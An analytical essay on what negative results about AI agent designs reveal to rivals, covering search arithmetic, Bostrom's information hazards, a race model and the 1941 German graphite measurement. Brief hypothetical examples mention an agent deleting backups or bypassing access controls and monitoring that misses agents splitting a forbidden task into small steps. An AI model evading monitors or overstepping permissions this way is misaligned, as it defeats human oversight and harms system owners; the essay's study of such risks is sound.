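# What negative results about AI agent designs tell competitors

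## What a negative result tells a rival developer

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, searches the web, runs code or sends messages, then uses the results to choose its next step. Two agents that run on the same model can behave very differently because the developer also chooses which tools the agent may use, how it plans, what it keeps in memory, whether several copies share the work, and who or what checks an action before it takes effect. A design is one full set of these choices, and the design space is the set of designs a developer might try. The number of possible designs multiplies with each added choice, so five choices with four options each give 1,024 designs.

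A negative result is a finding that a design or method does not do what its developer wanted. A "fails" verdict means that the design does not perform its task. For example, a company has five copies of a model vote on how to book each invoice, and a third of the invoices still end up in the wrong account. An "unsafe" verdict means that the design behaves dangerously, however well it performs. An agent with unrestricted access to a company's servers might finish every job on time but delete the backups whenever it needed disk space. A rival who cares little about backups may find that result encouraging, because the agent does get the work done.

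*Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), which urges machine-learning researchers to publish their failures, uses a narrower definition. It counts a result as negative when an experiment fails to show that a method predicts better than existing ones. A developer's bar for performance may be lower, since an agent that only matches its competitors but costs half as much is a success.

A rival developer that learns of a negative result can drop that design from the ones it has yet to try. Karl and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers waste a great deal of computing on ideas that others have already tried, because nobody published the failures.

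Any AI system built to make predictions could produce negative results that are useful to a rival. One example is the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. People would ask it whether an agent design works or is safe, and a competitor could use each "no". Each such answer might therefore be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information.

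Researchers already use cruder predictors to prune agent designs. In *AgentSquare* (2024), a language model scores each new combination of parts based on how earlier combinations did, and the search drops the unpromising ones without running them. *AgentSwift* (2025) borrows the idea from neural architecture search, the automated search for good network structures, where researchers also faced a large design space and expensive tests. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) replaces the language model with a predictor trained for the purpose, and reports accuracy up to 6.9% better than strong baselines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measure of the benefit in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* Their agent for machine-learning tasks predicts which solution will do better before it runs any. It converged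 six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and its results were 6% better. A competitor who learned of such predictions would probably save something similar, though this is an inference, since these savings went to the predictor's own user.

### Counting the trials

Suppose k of N possible designs work, and a rival tries the designs one at a time in random order until one succeeds. The expected number of trials is (N+1)/(k+1). *The Probability Distribution for Draws Until First Success Without Replacement* (Ahlgren, 2014) proves this textbook result, along with the variance.

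Suppose the N designs are lined up in the random order in which the rival will try them. The k working designs divide the N−k duds into k+1 stretches, which by symmetry hold (N−k)/(k+1) duds each on average. The rival works through the first stretch, and the next trial succeeds. With 100 designs of which 4 work, the 96 duds fall into five stretches averaging 19.2, so the rival needs 20.2 trials on average. Luck plays a large part. Ahlgren's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 16 trials, and half of all such searches end by the sixteenth trial.

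News about the designs shortens the search by very different amounts:

| What the rival hears | Where it searches | Expected trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 designs, 4 working | 20.2 |
| One design is a dud | 99 designs, 4 working | 20.0 |
| A class of 48 designs, all duds, fails | 52 designs, 4 working | 10.6 |
| One named design works | That design | 1 |
| A class of 48 fails, but 1 of them works | 52 designs, 3 working | 13.3 |
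| A class of 48 fails, but 2 of them work | 52 designs, 2 working | 17.7 |
| A class of 48 fails, but 3 of them work | 52 designs, 1 working | 26.5 |
| A class of 48 fails, but all 4 working designs are in it | 52 duds, then the class | 61.8 |

When four designs work, ruling out one dud saves a rival a fifth of a trial on average, because the rival has a one in five chance of testing that dud before finding a working design. In general, if k designs work, each dud ruled out saves an average of 1/(k+1) of a trial, whatever the size of the design space. The saving grows as fewer designs work. It is half a trial if only one works, and a whole trial if none does, since the rival would otherwise test every design.

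A class verdict is a negative result that covers a whole group of designs, such as "agents that rewrite their own instructions lose track of long tasks". A class verdict that covers 48 duds saves a rival a fifth of a trial for each one, or 9.6 trials in total, which roughly halves the search. Learning the name of one working design saves twice as many trials. Negative results would have to cover all 96 duds to save that many.

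A negative result can also be wrong, rejecting designs that would in fact work, but a rival may still benefit from it. If the 48 rejected designs include two of the four that work, the rival skips half the working designs and nearly half the failures, and it still needs fewer trials on average (17.7) than it would without the result. It needs more only if the rejected class contains three or all four of the working designs. If the class contains all four, the rival tries the 52 other designs first, then returns to the rejected ones and needs another 9.8 trials on average. The total of 61.8 is about three times what it would have needed without the result. A rival that never returned to the rejected designs would not find a working one.

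A list of 48 rejects drawn by lot would leave the average at exactly 20.2, because it only reshuffles an order that was already random. So a source that rejects duds more often than it rejects working designs shortens the search on average, even with its mistakes, provided that those mistakes are independent of one another and the rival puts off rejected designs without ruling them out.

### Which verdicts save the most

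A negative result saves a rival only the trials it would have run, so its value is the chance that the rival would have tried the design, multiplied by the cost of trying it. Developers begin with what looks promising, often with what everyone else is using, so the most valuable negative results are about designs that are plausible, popular and expensive to try. The chance is close to one for the design at the top of every developer's list and zero for an agent that picks its plan by tossing a coin. If a rival instead tried designs in random order until it found one of four that work, its chance of trying any given failed design would be one in five.

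Karl and colleagues reach a similar view in considering what journals and conferences should publish. They see little sense in publishing a failure that anyone could have foreseen, unless demonstrating it takes immense effort. In discussing popularity, they recall that two teams independently developed GoogLeNet and VGG, both well-known image-recognition networks, at the same time. Duplicated successes like these are visible because both teams publish. But as Lee (2026) observes in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, a researcher who repeats an abandoned and unpublished attempt finds no record of the first.

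Language models can now predict the results of some machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competition tasks, with half the changes meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then predicted the result of each change before seeing it. Over 269 changes, the best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variance in outcomes. The researchers estimate that the idea it ranked highest would bring, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

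A rival with a strong predictive model can discard many bad ideas on its own, so it learns little from a competitor's negative results on them. It learns more from failures that the model would have predicted to be unlikely. A developer with only weaker predictors has more to learn from other people's failures. The gap between predictors is wide. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, explained only 13% of the variance. However, the tasks were small, and none involved designing an agent.

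Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI companies divide their spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier could learn what works from the leaders, skip much of the exploration and put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and they call the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

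Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more skeptical. Both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they have learned from the frontier has not removed the cost of experimenting. These figures are about training models, not designing agents, and the knowledge is mostly about what succeeds. The figures show that pruning might reduce a large expense, but give no sign yet that rivals have reduced it by much.

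### Why a failed experiment rules out little

In machine learning, a test result is more often a fact about one attempt than about the design itself, and the arithmetic so far does not account for this. A success proves that at least one version of a design works, but a failure proves only that the tested version did not work with that code, those settings and that data. Karl and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, noting that the researchers may have tuned the method badly, tried it on the wrong type of problem or made an error in the code. They answer that positive results deserve the same suspicion, since a tiny improvement may come from a lucky setting or a favorable choice of data. That answer is fair for tiny improvements, but it has less force when an agent plainly completes work that earlier agents could not.

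Lee sorts failures into experiments with flawed methods, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. A large clinical trial that finds no benefit belongs to the second group. He notes that a preliminary computer experiment may have failed to converge only because of an implementation choice.

Bugs are the simplest cause of mistaken negative results. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) give rules for AI agents that run experiments on their own, each written in response to a mistake they had observed. One rule is "An experiment crash is a bug, not a bad idea." An agent had run out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It then found that the code built a large matrix unnecessarily. After the agent replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.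 Had the agent stopped at its first conclusion, it would have recorded a mistaken negative result with a plausible explanation.

It is unclear how often a negative result reflects a faulty implementation rather than a bad idea. Bansal and colleagues had two models each implement the same 66 ideas. The two models' scores were nearly the same for 58 of the ideas, including 25 for which they were identical. In the few cases where the scores differed substantially, either the idea left choices open or one implementation failed, for instance because a model set its own time limit and stopped before training had finished. So for small changes with precise instructions, the result seldom depends on which person or model writes the code. A new agent design is a larger change and is less precisely specified, which leaves more room for error.

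Too little data can also make a good design look ineffective. Suppose a new agent completes 60% of tasks and its predecessor completes 50%. If the developer tests each on 20 tasks, the new agent will fail to outscore the older one about three times in ten. With 500 tasks each, that happens less than once in a thousand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the general rule that a negative result is informative only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect, and it recommends keeping inconclusive results labeled as inconclusive.

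A subtler problem is that trying too few settings can hide a real effect. Before training a model, a developer fixes its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws, the regular curves along which language models improve as they grow, in models with 4 to 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers). With 4 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, they saw no law, although one was present. With 16 they could not estimate it reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was the estimate accurate. At 4 million parameters, just 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

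The first figure implies that four random tries on the smallest model will all miss about 72% of the time. Suppose a test of an agent design missed a working design that often, and a rival gave the design an even chance of working. A negative result should then lower the rival's estimate from 50% to about 42%, which is little reason to abandon the design. If the test missed only one working design in twenty, a negative result should lower the estimate to about 5%.

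A poor setting can also reverse a comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on two versions of a data set, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The version with looser duplicate removal did better at one ordinary learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one. They found that with a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 data sets on small models agreed closely with the ranking on larger, carefully tuned ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on small models alone cannot establish this agreement, so it has to be checked with further experiments at larger scale.

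The most instructive case involves the number format used in training, which few people thought of as a setting. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives rewards for good ones and adjusts. Large systems use one program to generate the answers and another to train the model, and rounding errors make the two disagree slightly about the model's probabilities, which often causes training to collapse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the BF16 format, which stores the fraction part of a number in 7 bits, where the older FP16 uses 10.

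Researchers collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training algorithm should bring it close to 100%. In the BF16 number format, a version of the widely used algorithm GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then deteriorated. The researchers consider an algorithm that fails this test unreliable or fundamentally flawed, but in the FP16 format the algorithms they compared trained stably and performed almost alike.

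Researchers disagree even about why training collapses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their experiments. They stabilized training by halving the learning rate in steps after the model's answers suddenly grew longer. Using FP16 and lowering the learning rate both keep the same algorithm, so under either explanation, a rival would have been wrong to drop the algorithm after hearing only that it collapses.

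BF16 was also the standard format across the field, so laboratories that tested the algorithm separately could all have seen it collapse and taken one another's failures as confirmation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that laboratories with identical software and equipment may share systematic errors. Verdicts on a whole class of designs are the most exposed to this danger, because one hidden fault can make every design in the class fail. Such a fault could put all four working designs among the 48 rejects, and a rival that believed the verdict could then need 61.8 trials instead of the 20.2 it would have needed if it had never heard the verdict.

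## Negative results in Bostrom's typology of information hazards

A negative result that spares a rival some work may harm whoever paid for the original experiment. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. It excludes false information, such as the belief that a safe drug causes cancer, so a mistaken negative result about an agent design is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. A true report that the design failed a certain test could still be one, even if the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

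The harm may also be slight or never happen, as Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* emphasizes, so calling a negative result an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

Bostrom sorts hazards in two ways, by how the information travels (the first four below) and by what harm it does (the last three). The examples in the right-hand column are not his.

| Hazard | Source of the risk | A negative result that would fit |
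|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific data, such as a pathogen's genome | The full logs of a failed test |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | "Agents that rewrite their own instructions lose track of long tasks" |
| Attention | A reminder that something already public is potent | A warning that a well-known design is too dangerous to use |
| Signaling | What an act reveals about whoever performs it | A report from which rivals can tell that a company is stuck |
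| Enemy | Information that strengthens a possible attacker | News that a safeguard does not work |
| Competitiveness | Information that strengthens a rival, who may mean no harm | A list of designs that a rival can skip |
| Intellectual property | A rival's acquisition of a firm's intellectual property | The same list, in the hands of an employee who changes jobs |

None of the roughly thirty entries in Bostrom's table covers negative results. His data and idea hazards are mostly recipes and discoveries, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the idea of using fission to make a bomb. He notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others to repeat it, but he does not discuss demonstrating that something is not possible.

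A finding that an agent design fails fits more easily among the harms. Information can be a competitiveness hazard simply because a rival gains from it, as when another job applicant knows more and gets the job. Bostrom observes that firms learn from competitors by watching their production, taking their products apart and hiring their staff. Taking a product apart reveals little about failed designs, since the product contains only the design that worked, so competitors probably learn more about failures by hiring staff. If negative results instead helped every developer build dangerous agents sooner, the harm would be what Bostrom calls a development hazard, which does not depend on who is competing with whom.

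### Pointing to avenues and ruling them out

Of Bostrom's arguments, the one about attention is closest to how pruning shortens a search. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and must search for the one most likely to succeed. Drawing attention to a few potent ones shortens that search. If defenders talk mainly about viruses, an attacker may infer that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions help the attacker.

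Ruling out avenues shortens the same search, but usually by much less. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 avenues are potent. A hint that all ten lie within a certain group of 50 would cut a random search from an average of 91 trials to fewer than five. A report that the other 950 are useless is equivalent and would save just as many trials. But an expert can often name a promising group without testing anything, while ruling out 950 avenues takes either many tests or a theory that covers them all. Ruling out a single useless avenue saves only about a tenth of a trial on average. Negative results are worth as much as hints only when few options remain. If a developer has two candidate designs and knows that exactly one works, it can infer from the failure of one that the other works.

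A negative result about a defense can also show attackers a method that works. Suppose a company finds that its monitoring software misses agents that split a forbidden task into small steps. An attacker who reads this result learns how to evade the software.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers in 2013 reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. The journal agreed to their request to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence. That made the toxin harder to produce, but it also restricted who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the strain, their tests contradicted the finding about antitoxins. Secrecy had probably delayed the correction of a mistaken negative result.

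### When an "unsafe" verdict attracts

Developers seldom study the safety of an agent that cannot do its job, so a finding that a design is unsafe suggests that it performs well. Whether a rival then avoids the design depends on the source of the danger. An agent that deletes customers' files because it confuses their names has a defect, which is of no use to the rival either. But if the agent is dangerous because it can get around every access control between it and its goal, anyone who wants to break into computers learns which design to copy. A rival may also adopt an unsafe design because it believes that it can fix the fault, or that other people will bear the harm.

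Lewis and colleagues give two examples of warnings that drew interest to the weapons they warned about. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they considered such weapons useful, and it developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program. Both warnings were attention hazards. Neither was a test result or supplied a method, so they show that a warning alone can be enough to start a program, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

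Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in their taxonomy of biological information hazards, describe how the same thing could happen between colleagues. A careful researcher mentions a promising line of work they dropped because it might end in catastrophe, and an overly optimistic colleague takes it up.

Warnings also keep people out of danger. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. The Australian government thought publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got alarming results, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing, so anyone who later tried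 the same experiment would have had no warning.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes a warning system for AI. Developers would promptly tell one another about important alignment problems, where a model does not behave as intended. They would only outline how the model was trained, but would share more if "a certain class of methods" was to blame. Regulators could also keep lists of high-risk or banned training approaches.

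An entry on such a list would be a deliberately published class verdict. It would spare careful developers a dangerous experiment, but a reckless developer might use the list as a guide to powerful methods. The paper describes a similar danger in publishing tests of what models can do, since evidence that a new kind of attack is possible could attract investment in it.

Hiding an "unsafe" verdict can also reveal it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues consider late attempts at secrecy especially counterproductive, because a public dispute over whether to release a finding shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most.

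The same inference could mislead the rival when the hidden result is that a design fails. If the rival notices that a company is hiding its work on the design and concludes that the design is good, it will spend money on something that doesn't work.

### What a failure reveals about its author

Bostrom's signaling hazard concerns what an act reveals about the person or organization behind it. If a company reports in June that its agents cannot work unsupervised for a whole day, rivals learn roughly how far it had got by then, or how far it wants them to think it had got. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* raises this concern about test results in general. A developer that learns from such results that it is falling behind may sacrifice safety to catch up.

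That concern rests on a mathematical model of a technology race, first presented in the working paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and later published as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a random research capability x between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states. To each state, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, and a disaster is worth 0, where η measures the enmity between the two.

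The chance that state 1 wins is e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)). The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance counts. When m is 0, each state has an even chance, and when m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a scenario in which neither state knows any capability, even its own, with a private scenario in which each knows only its own and a public scenario in which each knows both. For their example values of μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, and assuming the better performer always wins, their formulas give a 20% risk of disaster when neither state knows any capability. The risk is about 49.5% in the private scenario and, on average, almost exactly the same in the public one. In this example, the extra risk comes from states learning their own strength,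 because weak states then cut safety to stay in the race.

In the public scenario, when the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the gap between the two states divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance, and at 0.9 or more the leader takes no risk. When the states are close, a small cut in safety can decide the race, so both keep cutting. A state that is far behind cannot catch up however much safety it gives up, so the leader can be careful.

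In this illustration, public knowledge is the more dangerous kind only when the race is decisive (m above about 6), though the two risks are nearly equal in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with searching a wide space of ideas for one that works, which fairly describes agent design. On that reading, openness about where developers stand would tend to lower the risk while nobody knows which designs will succeed.

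Negative results might gradually change this by narrowing the search. Competitors could then see more clearly what further effort will achieve. That would make the race more decisive, which generally raises the risk in the model. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States was certain enough to forecast how long a bomb would take, and the government greatly increased its spending.

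A reported failure can make a rival hurry more or less. A developer that hears the leader is stuck may decide it can catch up, and cut back on safety to do so. A leader that sees a rival failing at something it solved a year ago has less reason to hurry. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would not succeed. The model covers only what rivals learn about each other. In the model, news never improves a state's capability, so it leaves out the time a competitor saves by skipping a failed design.

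### Lists that name negative knowledge

Crawford and colleagues sort hazards mainly by whether an idea or its details reach a malicious person or a careless one, and they have no category for knowledge of what fails. Lewis and colleagues give two rules that could apply to such knowledge. If a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Knowing that one approach fails will rarely be the hardest piece. They also suggest that information is especially hazardous when it can replace a resource a bad actor lacks. Negative results replace trials, so they would help most where money or computing power is short.

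In AI governance, *Reproducibility* (2025) explicitly discusses negative results and identifies their scarcity as the danger. Because so few are published, researchers and governance experts have a poor understanding of what AI cannot do. The paper recommends more funding for conference workshops that encourage people to write up failures. Publishing many trivial ones, however, would create another of Bostrom's hazards, information-burying, in which irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find.

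The most explicit entry on negative results is in a list older than Bostrom's typology. Quist (1993) wrote *Security Classification of Information*, a manual for the US Department of Energy on how officials should decide what to keep secret. Its chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* lists ten ways in which technical information can help an adversary. One is by identifying "the methods that will not work", as well as the methods that will and the best of these, which saves the adversary time and money. Another is by revealing problems that are not obvious, so that the adversary can avoid them. Quist does not estimate how much an adversary saves by knowing about a failure. His example of savings is a successful warhead that cost about $10 million to develop, which an adversary who knew the approach could have developed for about $2 million.

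Bostrom does give a threshold for secrecy, taken from the Manhattan Project. In 1945, the project's leaders had to decide what to include in a public account of their work on the first atomic bombs. One of their rules allowed them to release anything that 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. By that standard, a failed agent design that three people tested for a month would not be worth hiding, but a finding that a whole class of designs fails would be if it took 30 researchers two years.

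The value of a secret also depends on who lacks it. Quist notes that uranium enrichment methods the Soviet Union had long mastered could still be very valuable to a country without nuclear weapons. Similarly, learning about a failure that every leading AI company already knows about could still save a newcomer months. Quist adds that the time an adversary loses can matter more than the effort it spends, since a delay in acquiring a weapon may decide a war.

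## The German graphite measurement of 1941

In January 1941 a physicist working for the German army reported that graphite was unsuitable for a nuclear reactor. Less than two years later, the Americans built the first working reactor, using graphite and uranium. The German report is a well-documented example of a mistaken negative result, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

Erich Bagge, who helped set up the German army's uranium project in September 1939, later recalled that its first task was to find out whether nuclear energy was feasible. He said a "no" would be as important as a "yes", because the enemy would then be unable to use it either. A mistaken "no" would give false comfort, since the enemy might not make the same mistake.

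### Why neutron absorption decides the matter

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, about 2.5 new neutrons. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction keeps itself going. In natural uranium, nearly all the fission that can sustain a reactor happens in the rare isotope uranium-235, which slow neutrons split far more readily than fast ones. The new neutrons come out fast, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons that bounce off them.

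A moderator that absorbs too many neutrons stops the reaction. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains the heavier hydrogen isotope deuterium, absorbs very few, but at the start of the war a Norwegian plant was making only about 20 liters a year. Industry already made graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton.

Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as a cross section, the target area the nucleus presents to a passing neutron, measured in barns. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, estimated in 1939 that carbon's absorption cross section was 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor would stop multiplying neutrons if the cross section reached 7.8 millibarns. Boron, a common impurity in graphite, has a cross section of hundreds of barns, so seven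 boron atoms per million carbon atoms more than double the absorption.

### Bothe's measurement

Walther Bothe, who later won a Nobel Prize, first tested a cube of rather impure graphite in June 1940. The result encouraged him to propose building a reactor from carbon and uranium oxide at once. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) translates his report on the test and the one that reversed its conclusion seven months later.

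For the second experiment, Bothe and Peter Jensen used blocks from the Siemens Plania works, probably the purest carbon made in bulk. They stacked the blocks into a sphere 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into water. The water sent slow neutrons back into the graphite, and a layer of cadmium around the sphere could block them. By measuring with and without the cadmium, Bothe and Jensen could tell how quickly the number of these neutrons fell toward the center.

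From readings 6 and 50 cm from the center they calculated the diffusion length L, which indicates how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. It gives the absorption cross section through the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, or bouncing off. Heisenberg's estimate implied a diffusion length of 61 cm, but Bothe and Jensen found 36. Because the length enters as a square, the graphite was absorbing about three times as much as expected, or 9.2 millibarns.

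To find out whether the carbon or some impurity was responsible for the excess absorption, Bothe and Jensen then burned 3.6 kg of graphite and pressed the 3.3 g of ash into a disk. If impurities in the ash explained the whole excess, the disk should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons that reached it, but it absorbed only 7%. They therefore attributed 1.7 millibarns to impurities and the other 7.5, give or take 1, to carbon itself. Although they had tested only one company's graphite, they concluded that carbon in general, even free of mineral impurities, could hardly serve as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched in uranium-235.

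At Columbia University in New York, Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi had measured 3.0 millibarns for carbon in April 1940. A repeat in Chicago in 1942 gave 4.9. Park and colleagues calculate a modern value of about 3.2, so Fermi's first figure was nearly right, although they think that faults in his method produced it. They also recalculated the absorption of the graphites themselves:

| Graphite | Wartime value (millibarns) | Corrected value (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
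|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Bothe's measurement of the Siemens graphite was about 20% too high. His figure for carbon was more than twice the true value, because he counted absorption that came mostly from boron as absorption by carbon.

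### Where the missing boron went

Heisenberg told an interviewer in 1967 that air between the blocks had spoiled the experiment, since nitrogen absorbs neutrons. Park and colleagues reject this explanation because, by their calculation, just 1% of air would have raised the absorption from 7.7 to 17.7 millibarns, far above any value Bothe measured.

Boron is the better explanation. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, calls the experiment well conceived and well executed but corrupted by impurities that nobody had appreciated. Bothe had considered impurities and had reasons to dismiss them. A colleague's spectroscopic analysis of electrographite had found no boron. Bothe also reasoned that any impurities that survived the furnace in which Siemens made the graphite, at about 2,400°C, would remain in the ash when the graphite was burned at a much lower temperature. Chemists learned only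 in the 1950s that some of the boron sits inside the graphite crystals and, when the graphite burns, combines with oxygen and escapes as vapor.

Bothe also used too low a figure for scattering, 4 barns instead of about 4.9, which inflated his result. The Americans made nearly the same mistake, because both sides relied on a measurement published at Columbia in 1935.

The Columbia group ran into the boron puzzle in the same month, January 1941, when Fermi burned some American graphite and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its boron content implied. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who worked with him, suspected that boron was escaping in the fire. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon, replied that any such loss would be small, much as Bothe had assumed. But Szilard kept pressing the manufacturers about boron, and the group had reason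 to persist because it already had a low value for carbon's neutron absorption.

The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle solved the puzzle almost as quickly. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's report, he found between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite and suggested that boron might have escaped during burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed the figure to about 7. Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe could have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost the American value of 1942, if he had known of Hanle's result and used a better figure for scattering. But to keep the project secret, the army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, so Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's findings directly.

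### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought that secrecy was alien to science and that a chain reaction wouldn't work.

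The discovery of fission made the danger real. When Szilard proposed secrecy early in 1939, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who didn't reply. In March, Joliot published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing but was holding back its papers. Szilard's allies won promises of support from prominent British physicists and from a rival laboratory in Washington, then cabled Paris again.

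Joliot refused because his team doubted that everyone would keep such a pact and feared losing credit and funding to whoever broke it. A mistaken American news item had also led them to believe that the main facts were already public. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. According to Weart, this positive result prompted German scientists to alert their government, which helped start the German project.

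A year later, Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the absorption value for carbon. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, came to agree with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the number secret, which he did. In June the physicist Gregory Breit began persuading journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee for vetting, and within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on the subject. By then, Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Americans had concluded that graphite and uranium were probably the easiest route to a chain reaction.

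So the Americans withheld a positive result. They weren't protecting Bothe's mistake, which he didn't make until the following January, but their silence may have helped it survive. A German physicist who read that carbon absorbs 3.0 millibarns would have noticed that the number matched Heisenberg's estimate and was less than half of Bothe's. Hanle's boron would then have been the obvious explanation. Withholding a positive result can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected, even when nobody knows the mistake exists.

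Weart thinks that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He also shows that secrecy hurt the Americans' friends. French physicists who had settled on deuterium escaped to England in 1940, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Knowing the American number could have redirected them too.

### Did the measurement decide Germany's choice?

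In Reed's account, the measurement led military administrators to give up graphite for heavy water and set the German program back irreparably. *Piles of piles* (2020) also describes the consequences as profound. Germany never obtained enough heavy water for a working reactor.

Park and colleagues argue that Germany gave up graphite because it lacked the materials. Their main evidence is the Army Ordnance Office's February 1942 review of the project. The officials knew by then that Bothe's graphite had contained boron, and they wrote that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than he had reported. They still rejected carbon, because making it any purer was "practically impossible." According to some histories, the army ruled out purer graphite because of cost, but the officials did not mention cost in the review's passages on carbon.

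The supply of raw material supports this account. Manufacturers make the best graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Siemens had imported its coke from America until January 1940. It then switched to poorer coke made from coal, while the steel industry was short of coke of any kind. Heavy water was also attractive for reasons unrelated to Bothe's measurement. In 1940 Höcker had calculated that it would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon.

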